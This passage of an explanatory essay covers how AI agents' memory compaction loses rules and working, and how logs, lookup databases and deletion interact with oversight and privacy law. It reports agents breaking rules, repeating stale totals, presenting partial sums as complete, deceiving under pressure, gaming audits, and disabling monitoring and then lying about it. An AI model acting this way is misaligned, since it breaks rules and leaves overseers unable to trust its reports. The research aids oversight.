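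The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task but may drop rules, which are needed "only to continue correctly". The agent can also recover its progress by rereading its files, whereas a request to leave one folder alone may exist only in the conversation. Bartlett's readers similarly remembered events that advanced the story and forgot details that didn't matter to the plot.

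### When a lost rule becomes a broken one

An agent that has forgotten a rule may still happen to obey it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models in situations where forgetting the rule would matter. In one, a company rule forbids the agent to email anyone outside the company. The agent works through a long series of harmless tasks, the software compacts the history, and the user then asks the agent to email an outside lawyer.

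No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of 189 test runs. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that were never given a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time.

Chen had three other models check 81 of the compacted histories for the rule. By majority vote, they found it in 18, and none of those runs contained a violation. Where the rule was missing, the violation rate was 40%. Those summaries might also have been worse in other ways, so Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule 60% of the time. It never did so when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Across all seven models, copying the rule back in after compaction reduced violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens.

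How an agent behaves after its history is summarized depends heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% of the time when it worked from DeepSeek's. The length of the summary also matters. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

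Compaction increased violations much less for rules that models had learned in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but only by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Models tend to follow these norms whatever their context contains, because training has put them into the models' weights, which compaction doesn't change. A company's own rules usually exist only in the context window, but developers can protect them by putting them in the standing instructions that the software carries over unchanged. In a test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rules were placed there.

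Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link between losing rules and breaking them. They checked each rule after each compaction in the runs where agents were rebuilding programs. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it (0.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs. In 10 of them it did so before any compaction, so forgetting can't have been the reason in those 10 runs.

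The two results are compatible. Chen's tests always ended with a request for the forbidden action, while an agent rebuilding a program may go hours without any reason to use the internet. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again. Yue's inbox was closer to Chen's tests, because the task led to the action the rule was meant to prevent.

A system has to identify the user's rules before it can restore them to a summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, pick out the standing instructions and attach a list of them to each summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. On multiple-choice questions about what to do next, models with the list chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it.

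### A total without its receipt

Compaction can also keep the wrong thing. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied what happens when a model has made a mistake, a note carries the mistake into a new session, and someone then tries to correct it. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2:

7 × $4 + 9 × $2 = $28 + $18 = $46

Kwon inserted a false remark that the pens came to $27, so the model calculated $28 + $27 = $55. A new session then started with only a short note from the old one. The user pointed out that the pen subtotal was wrong and asked the model to recheck it.

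If the note lists the items and their prices, the model can work out the correct total of $46. If the note keeps only the total of $55, the correction is true but useless, because the model no longer has the number of pens or their price and could only guess the new total. None of the models Kwon tested, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, recovered the right total from notes like this.

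A model in this position should say that it can't recalculate the total. In ordinary text, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so. Grok 4.3 gave a wrong answer 57% of the time, always the old total, and Llama gave one 17% of the time, often the old total. Both always abstained when the note was empty. DeepSeek's chat model and the small Qwen2.5 7B also gave wrong answers much more often when the note contained the old total than when it was empty.

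The other four behaved better only when they could decline to answer. Software often requires a model to fill in a form, and Kwon repeated the test using a form with a required number field. The table shows how often six of the models gave a wrong answer in ordinary text and how often they entered the old wrong total in the required field.

| Model | Wrong answer in ordinary text | Old total in a compulsory field |
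|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

When the note was empty but the form was the same, no model entered the old total. Some made up a number, but made-up numbers tend to change between attempts. When the note contained the old total, Grok and Claude Sonnet entered it every time, so asking them ten times would have made the error look more reliable. When the form also accepted "INSUFFICIENT" as an answer, the GPT and Claude models went back to abstaining, and Grok abstained too. Llama gave more wrong answers than when it answered in ordinary text.

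A form can also hide a model's doubts. In a test with real booking dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 entered a wrong time on the answer line in about half the cases, but always added that the time was unverified. A person would notice the warning, but a program that reads only the time would book the wrong one.

Kwon found the same thing with actions, using 12 simulated customer-service cases in which the agent's note no longer included what the customer had originally asked for. When the agent could transfer the customer to a human, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 always did, and Grok 4.3 did so 93% of the time. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange 79% of the time and Grok 92% of the time. Claude mostly refused to act and made the wrong exchange only 4% of the time.

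### Notes that keep the working

Kwon's remedy is to keep the items and prices but leave out the total, which a model can always recalculate. When Kwon wrote such notes by hand, models recovered the right answer to the arithmetic problems at least 99% of the time. Short notes that kept the wrong total were useless, and padding them with filler text until they were at least as long as the others did not help.

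A real agent has to write its own notes without knowing which facts a later correction will need. When Kwon asked Llama to write notes that kept the working, models reading them recovered between 49% and 88% of the answers, depending on the reader and the type of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote better notes and solved all 32 arithmetic problems from them. Much of the weakness therefore came from the model that wrote the notes, and it may shrink as models improve.

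Even with better models, the approach is limited by the length of the note. A 600-character note had room for about 14 purchases. When there were more, some were left out, and the correct total again couldn't be worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 then added up the purchases it could see and presented the result as the full total, without any warning, in all 96 tests. This is arguably worse than repeating an old mistake, because the sum is correct for the purchases in the note and looks freshly checked.

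When the note included a line stating how many of the original items it contained, Claude instead pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 tests. But the model has to use the line, and Llama mentioned the gap in only 6 of 96 tests. A safer check is for the software to compare the total calculated from the shortened note with the total from the full list when it writes the note, and reject the note if they differ.

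Errors also spread when an agent writes each note from the one before. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases and planted a false subtotal at the first. When the notes kept only the total, about seven of the eight totals came out wrong. A correction at the end never recovered the right total, because the notes had dropped the information needed to fix it. Without the planted error, the same chains produced no mistakes, so the errors in this test came from the false subtotal rather than from repeated summarizing.

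Kwon planted most of the errors and chose problems with short, checkable answers. In the ten cases where Llama made its own arithmetic mistakes and then lost the working, it abstained every time. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a bad note can do than of how often agents write one. They also concern answers that follow from a few recorded facts, whereas a judgment based on scattered remarks in a long conversation has no short record of its basis that an agent could keep.

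### Plans that pass for facts

A summary written for an agent usually mixes what happened with what should happen next. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 requests for summaries from widely used agents, and 21 of them included a request for decisions or next steps. The model that writes the summary therefore has to interpret the task as well as report on it, and it writes both the interpretation and the facts in the same kind of sentence.

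In one example, a user asked an agent to reply to a friend named Leslie with movie titles "as per their request". Leslie had asked for only some of the titles in the user's notes. The summary contained the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", and the agent sent every title.

Min and Chen analyzed 667 summaries that OpenClaw's method produced while an agent worked in simulated apps. They used another model to check whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or the previous summary. Nearly all names, numbers and other identifiers had one, but 67.7% of the open to-dos and 86.1% of the entries listing what the user was still waiting for did not.

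These percentages overstate the problem. The user's original request didn't count as a source, so an entry that correctly repeated it could count as unsupported. So could a plan, which isn't a mistake just because no app reported it. The failures are better evidence. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in what the apps had returned, and 3 others contradicted it. Min and Chen don't report how often successful runs also followed unsupported entries, so their results can't show how risky a typical unsupported entry is.

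The software in these tests never compacted the user's original request, so the agent that texted Leslie could still read "as per their request" but followed the summary instead. Keeping an instruction word for word may not be enough if a confidently worded paraphrase of it appears later.

People also confuse sources, as Bartlett's readers did when they remembered their own explanations as part of the story. But unlike human memory, an agent's context window labels which text came from the user, a tool or the model itself. Compaction removes those labels when it merges the text into a summary. It also discards the model's stored intermediate results, which seem to help the model report where an answer came from. The agent's confusion therefore results from how developers write summaries, which they could change. Hermes, another agent, already starts every summary with a notice that the model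 should treat it as background, not as instructions.

Agents can also lose track of what they have already done. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, restored the same moment in a task twice and let the agent continue, once from the recent history and once from a summary of it. With the summary, the agent more often tried actions that the apps rejected and more often repeated calls it had already made. An agent could send the same payment twice, as a person might take a second dose of medication after forgetting the first.

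Missing facts can't be the whole explanation, because the agent could look up nearly everything again in the apps. Min and colleagues suspect that a summary weakens the effect of recent events, which in the full history show the agent how far along it is in the task. In their tests, deleting the oldest text and keeping the rest word for word worked about as well as summarizing, except when the context was extremely small. Then the agent solved 42.2% of tasks with deletion and 72.8% with summaries.

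To solve this, Min and Chen delete every entry without a source before the agent sees the summary. The agent then has to work out its next step from the facts and the original request. In tests with two models and two sets of tasks, this raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. But the filter recognizes only app results and earlier summaries as sources, and it relies on the agent still being able to see the original request. Partway through a longer session, Yue gave the instruction to wait. The filter could have deleted that instruction even if the summary had kept it, unless a developer had made the filter count a user's later messages as sources.

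## Keeping an exact record outside a forgetful model

Compaction removes text from an agent's context window, but the software that runs the agent can save the same text to a file first. Similarly, aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators don't have to rely on the account of a pilot who may misremember the last minutes before an accident.

An agent's memory is the information about the past that can influence what it does next. A record is what someone else can check afterwards, and the agent may have no access to it. The two are easy to confuse because one file can serve as both. But an agent could forget much as people do while its developer keeps an exact log of everything it did.

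### Four risks and four principles

Deception is one of four kinds of trouble DeChant expects from agents that remember their own past. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to carry out a long secret plan it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to act illegally in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a very crude memory, and the extra reasoning may have caused the increase, so this is weak evidence about agents that remember for months.

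Agents may also retain things that people would prefer them to forget. Someone could use a household robot to spy on others in the home, and a government could demand an agent's memories to look for forbidden political activity. Memory can improve an agent's situational awareness, meaning its knowledge of its own circumstances. An agent that remembers past safety audits might learn when they happen and behave well only then.

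DeChant still worries that nobody can predict what an agent will remember or how it will use those memories. For example, a robot might see its owner fetch sugar from the apartment next door. When someone later asks it to bake cookies, it might walk into that apartment for sugar, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.

The same memories could make agents safer. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people will need some way to find out afterwards what it did. They have to know that before they can explain why it did it. DeChant adds that an agent's own history is unusually easy to withhold from it. An agent with internet access can look up most of what its developers left out of its training, but not its own past actions.

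Most of these risks arise because the agent can use its past, but most of the benefits require only that an overseer can see it. A log that overseers can read and the agent can't would provide much of the monitoring with less of the deception, situational awareness and unpredictability. But an exact log is worse for privacy than a hazy memory, even if the agent can't read it. Agents also need some memory to do long tasks, so a hidden log can't replace their own memory.

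DeChant proposes four principles for an AI agent's memory. People should be able to read it, users should be able to add or delete memories, memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. A text file outside the model can satisfy all four, but each is hard to satisfy with a memory that rebuilds the past during recall.

A compressed memory may be unreadable until someone asks a question, and the answer then depends partly on the question. DeChant accepts that people may have to read such memories indirectly, through summaries and answers, as long as these are accurate. But if one inspector had asked Loftus's students about cars that "hit" each other and another had asked about cars that "smashed" into each other, the two would have recorded different accounts of the same film.

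Deleting a memory is also harder if the agent can rebuild it from other fragments. DeChant suggests that users might add episodes the agent never experienced, for instance as warnings, but an agent with poor source monitoring could later report such an episode as something it had done.

DeChant points out that human memories are spread over many areas of the brain, and concludes that detachable AI memories will probably have to work very differently, which might make the AI less capable. A developer could keep an agent's memory fragments in a removable file, but the general knowledge that fills the gaps would stay in the weights, so the agent could still produce a plausible account of last Tuesday without the file.

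The ban on editing is meant to stop an agent from cheating. If its reward depends on performance that it reports from memory, it could earn more by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant allows some editing when a memory is first formed, but none afterwards. Human memory doesn't meet that standard, and an agent breaks the rule without trying to cheat each time it replaces a summary with a summary of that summary. To comply, a reconstructive system could rebuild an event for the task at hand, but the software must never save the result over the original.

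### A lie or a lost memory

Suppose an agent emails an outside lawyer against company rules and later tells its overseer that it didn't. Without a log, the overseer may never find out that this is false. Even if the lawyer mentions the email, the overseer can't tell whether the agent lied or forgot. Compaction may have removed the email from the agent's context, and the agent may then have guessed that it hadn't sent one because it usually follows the rules.

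A rough calculation shows how much forgetting weakens the evidence. Imagine 10,000 agents that have each sent a forbidden email. One in 100 is deceptive and falsely denies it half the time, which makes 50 lies. If the 9,900 honest agents have nearly exact memories and wrongly deny it 1% of the time, they add 99 mistakes:

50 ÷ (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

About a third of the false denials are then lies, which would justify investigating every one. If the honest agents forget more and wrongly deny the email 25% of the time, they add 2,475 mistakes:

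50 ÷ (50 + 2,475) ≈ 2%

The deceptive agents haven't changed, but their lies are now hidden among honest errors. An overseer who investigated every false denial would nearly always find that the agent had forgotten the information, and might reasonably stop checking.

By DeChant's argument, a forgetful agent should struggle to maintain an elaborate deception because it will lose track of its own story. It can still flatly deny everything, but a confabulating agent might do the same.

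A log of the agent's actions shows that the denial is false, but not why the agent made it. To investigate that, the overseer also needs a copy of what was in the agent's context when it answered. If the email wasn't in the context, the agent was probably guessing. If it was, forgetting probably doesn't explain the denial, though models sometimes overlook a line in a very long context. The two records can't prove that the agent intended to deceive, but together they rule out many innocent explanations.

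The agent must also be unable to switch the logging off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. The company had no satisfying explanation, and nothing in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) suggests that memory loss was the cause.

### Models that look facts up

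An external record can also supply the facts that a forgetful model lacks. Most systems that search documents use an ordinary model, whose weights still hold whatever it memorized in training. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models from the start to look up specific facts rather than memorize them.

The researchers use the example of a sentence about Napoleon's birth in Ajaccio on August 15, 1769. A model needs to learn that people have birthdays, birthplaces and mothers, because that applies to everyone. It can look up the date, the town and the mother's name. The researchers had GPT-4o mark specific facts like these in 1,000 documents, then trained a smaller model to do the same for a large collection of Wikipedia text. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each linking a subject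 and a relation to a value, such as "Napoleon" and "born on" to "August 15, 1769".

The training text still contained the facts, each preceded by a query to the database. But training did not correct the model's predictions for the facts themselves:

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ), for every token i outside a looked-up fact

The goldfish loss, by contrast, omits tokens regardless of their meaning. When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a query, the software inserts the closest match from the database, and the model continues.

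Zhao and colleagues tested the models by having them write short biographies and checking what share of the claims a trusted source supported. A lookup model with 382 million weights scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for one trained on the same text in the ordinary way. That is close to the 34.0% scored by Llama 2 7B, which is 18 times as large, though Llama was trained on much broader text. The lookup models did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of general language understanding. Still, roughly two thirds of the claims in the biographies had no support. Even with an exact database, a weak model can look up the wrong entry or write unsupported sentences between lookups.

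Giving an ordinary model whole documents sometimes works better than having a model look up facts in a database. In a test of completing factual statements, a 355-million-weight model given four Wikipedia articles was right 75.8% of the time, compared with 58.7% for a lookup model of the same size. The lookup model did slightly better on biographies. The database holds only facts that fit its format of subject, relation and value, so it leaves out much of what an article contains.

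*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) dropped that format. (This is a different Feldman from the one who argued that models may need to memorize rare examples.) Its database stores short stretches of any kind of text, and the model searches the database with its internal state instead of a written query. The table shows the scores of two models with 360 million weights, and of the lookup model without access to its database.

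| Test | Ordinary model | Lookup model | Lookup model without its database |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA (little-known subjects) | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore (biographies) | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The model's SimpleQA score is about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though both of those models are vastly larger. But SimpleQA is meant to measure what models know from memory, and this model could look up facts in a database while the other two could not. The last column is better evidence that the method works, because the model lost most of its advantage when the database was removed.

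Even without its database, the lookup model correctly completed a third of the statements and answered 9.2% of the trivia questions. Some of these answers may be good guesses. Others may be facts that the automatic marking missed, which the model would have learned in its weights during ordinary training.

The model also has to recognize when it needs to look something up. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model had sometimes answered from its weights when it shouldn't have. Feldman and colleagues found that most of its errors about little-known subjects came from retrieving the wrong entry, and that it rarely misused a correctly retrieved fact.

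This design also avoids a drawback of differential privacy, which doesn't distinguish private facts, such as Mr. Marlow's epilepsy, from harmless ones, such as the moonwort's botanical family. In a database each fact has its own entry, so someone who knows which one is private can delete it and keep the other.

Both groups tried such deletions on a standard test called TOFU, in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. After they deleted the entries, a statistical comparison found no difference between the model and one that had never had the facts, and the deletions didn't harm the model's other abilities. NPO, which changes the weights, reduced the model's general usefulness. However, the comparison could have missed a difference, and because it tests the whole set of facts together, it can't show whether the model still reveals a particular fact.

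### What survives deletion

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked deletions one at a time. They asked the model with 382 million weights about each fact in three conditions: with the database complete, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. A right answer in the last condition would have to come from the weights.

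The model's weights supplied the deleted answer in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests, or about 13 times. But when the model could still search the rest of the database, it sometimes rebuilt the missing fact from neighboring entries. In one example, the researchers deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C., as the capital of the United States. The model still answered correctly because it found another entry that gave Washington as the "seat of government" of the "Government of United States".

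How often this happened depended on what else was in the database. With the original database, the model still gave 0.7% of the deleted answers. Raeesi and Roed also built databases in which many entries pointed to the same answer, and with those the model still gave 13.6%. It had answered only about 33% of those questions correctly before the deletion, so deletion reduced the number of correct answers by little more than half. Raeesi and Roed designed these databases to make deletion difficult, with only 100 to 240 facts in each, so 13.6% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

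The model also gave false answers. In another database, the nearest surviving entry for the United States listed its largest city, and the model named New York City as the capital. Critics of forgetting would expect this mistake, but the search software contributed to it by returning the closest entry even when none was similar enough to the query. Raeesi and Roed did not test the setting that returns "unknown" in such cases, which might have prevented some of the errors.

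Raeesi and Roed conclude that how thoroughly the system forgets depends on whoever manages the database. To make it forget that Mr. Marlow has epilepsy, an administrator would also have to find the entries about his seizure medication and his appointments at the epilepsy clinic. They suggest deleting everything sufficiently similar to the target, or storing different wordings of a fact as links to a single entry. Deleting by similarity would presumably remove some facts that nobody had asked to delete.

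Agents that remember their users create a further problem because they store new private information every day, often in several forms. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in 500 sets of past conversations, with the user introducing each code as a private session token. They varied whether the agent's memory kept the user's exact words, a list of key personal facts, or one sentence per conversation. They then tried to extract the codes by asking for them directly, by asking what the agent remembered about the user, and by posing as developers who needed a dump of its memory.

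| What the memory keeps | Gemma 3 12B: useful recall | Gemma 3 12B: codes extracted | GPT-4o mini: useful recall | GPT-4o mini: codes extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key personal facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per conversation | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

"Useful recall" is the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. Keeping only key facts lowered useful recall by about 5 percentage points and reduced extraction by about 60%. This is the best direct support for forgetting in an external store, because the agent kept most of what was useful while holding less detail for an attacker to take.

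Retrieving more stored records for each question mattered only when the agent kept exact words. Going from one record to six raised Gemma's recall from 46% to 66%, but it also raised extraction from 47% to about 90%. With summaries, retrieving more records did not change extraction, because most of the codes were no longer in the memory.

The codes were easy to protect, however, because a summary tends to drop random strings, but a list of key personal facts would include "has epilepsy". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real deletion requests concern meaningful facts that can be paraphrased, and their check for exact codes would miss a paraphrase. The 60% reduction therefore probably overstates the protection for a diagnosis.

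They also used 50 of the conversation sets to test what happens when a user asks the agent to forget. When the software erased a code only from the original conversation, copies remained in the key-fact summaries. With Gemma, the researchers could extract codes from the summaries in 21% of cases both before and after deletion. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was 20% before and 22% after, so deleting the original did not protect codes already copied into a summary. Extraction fell to zero when the software also erased the code from the summary, dropped the affected text, or rewrote the summary from the cleaned conversation.

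A user's right to delete, DeChant's second principle, requires the software to track every copy it makes. A secret the user wants deleted may remain in a lossy summary, and in any exact log the developer keeps so that overseers can check the agent, so the software has to search both.

### Erasure and evidence

Suppose a European company uses AI to screen job applications and rejects a candidate. She may want the company to erase her personal data, but she may also need the system's log later to show that it treated her unfairly. European law protects both interests.

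Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company no longer needs the data for its original purpose. Exceptions include data that European or national law requires the company to keep and data needed in legal claims.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular the law on personal data, provides otherwise.

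The duty to keep logs does not apply where privacy law provides otherwise, and the right to erasure does not apply where the law requires the company to keep the data, so someone still has to decide which exception covers the rejected candidate's log entry.

These logging rules don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's current timeline, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into certain regulated products.

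A company could reduce the conflict by logging less, for example by recording that the system rejected application 4,182 at 3:15 p.m. without copying the application. But this log may not help the candidate much. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI systems work together, records of inputs, outputs, times and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from human oversight that nobody really exercised. Logs that captured this would contain more information about the people involved, including the company's own staff.

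An American court faced a similar choice in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other news organizations brought against OpenAI. The company normally removes chats from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes them. The news organizations wanted OpenAI to keep these deleted chats as possible evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that many privacy laws give users a right to deletion.

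By May, OpenAI had still not told the court whether it would take such steps without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to preserve and separate all output data it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, let the order stand. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025).

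If Stein was right, the chats that users keep are a biased sample of what they did. This makes user deletion a particular problem for accountability, since the people with the most to hide have the most reason to delete their chats. But the order also covered everyone who had deleted a chat about an illness or a divorce, though they had no part in the lawsuit.

OpenAI was the defendant, and its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the demand as an overreach. It says the company stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it. The obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the parties. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from the European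 Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and keep saving the output of certain agreed accounts. Months later, OpenAI therefore still had chats that many users outside Europe had deleted that summer.

The order never affected business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI does not store their prompts or the answers, so no court can make the company hand them over. If an AI agent run by one of these customers did serious harm, OpenAI would have no log to help investigators find out why.
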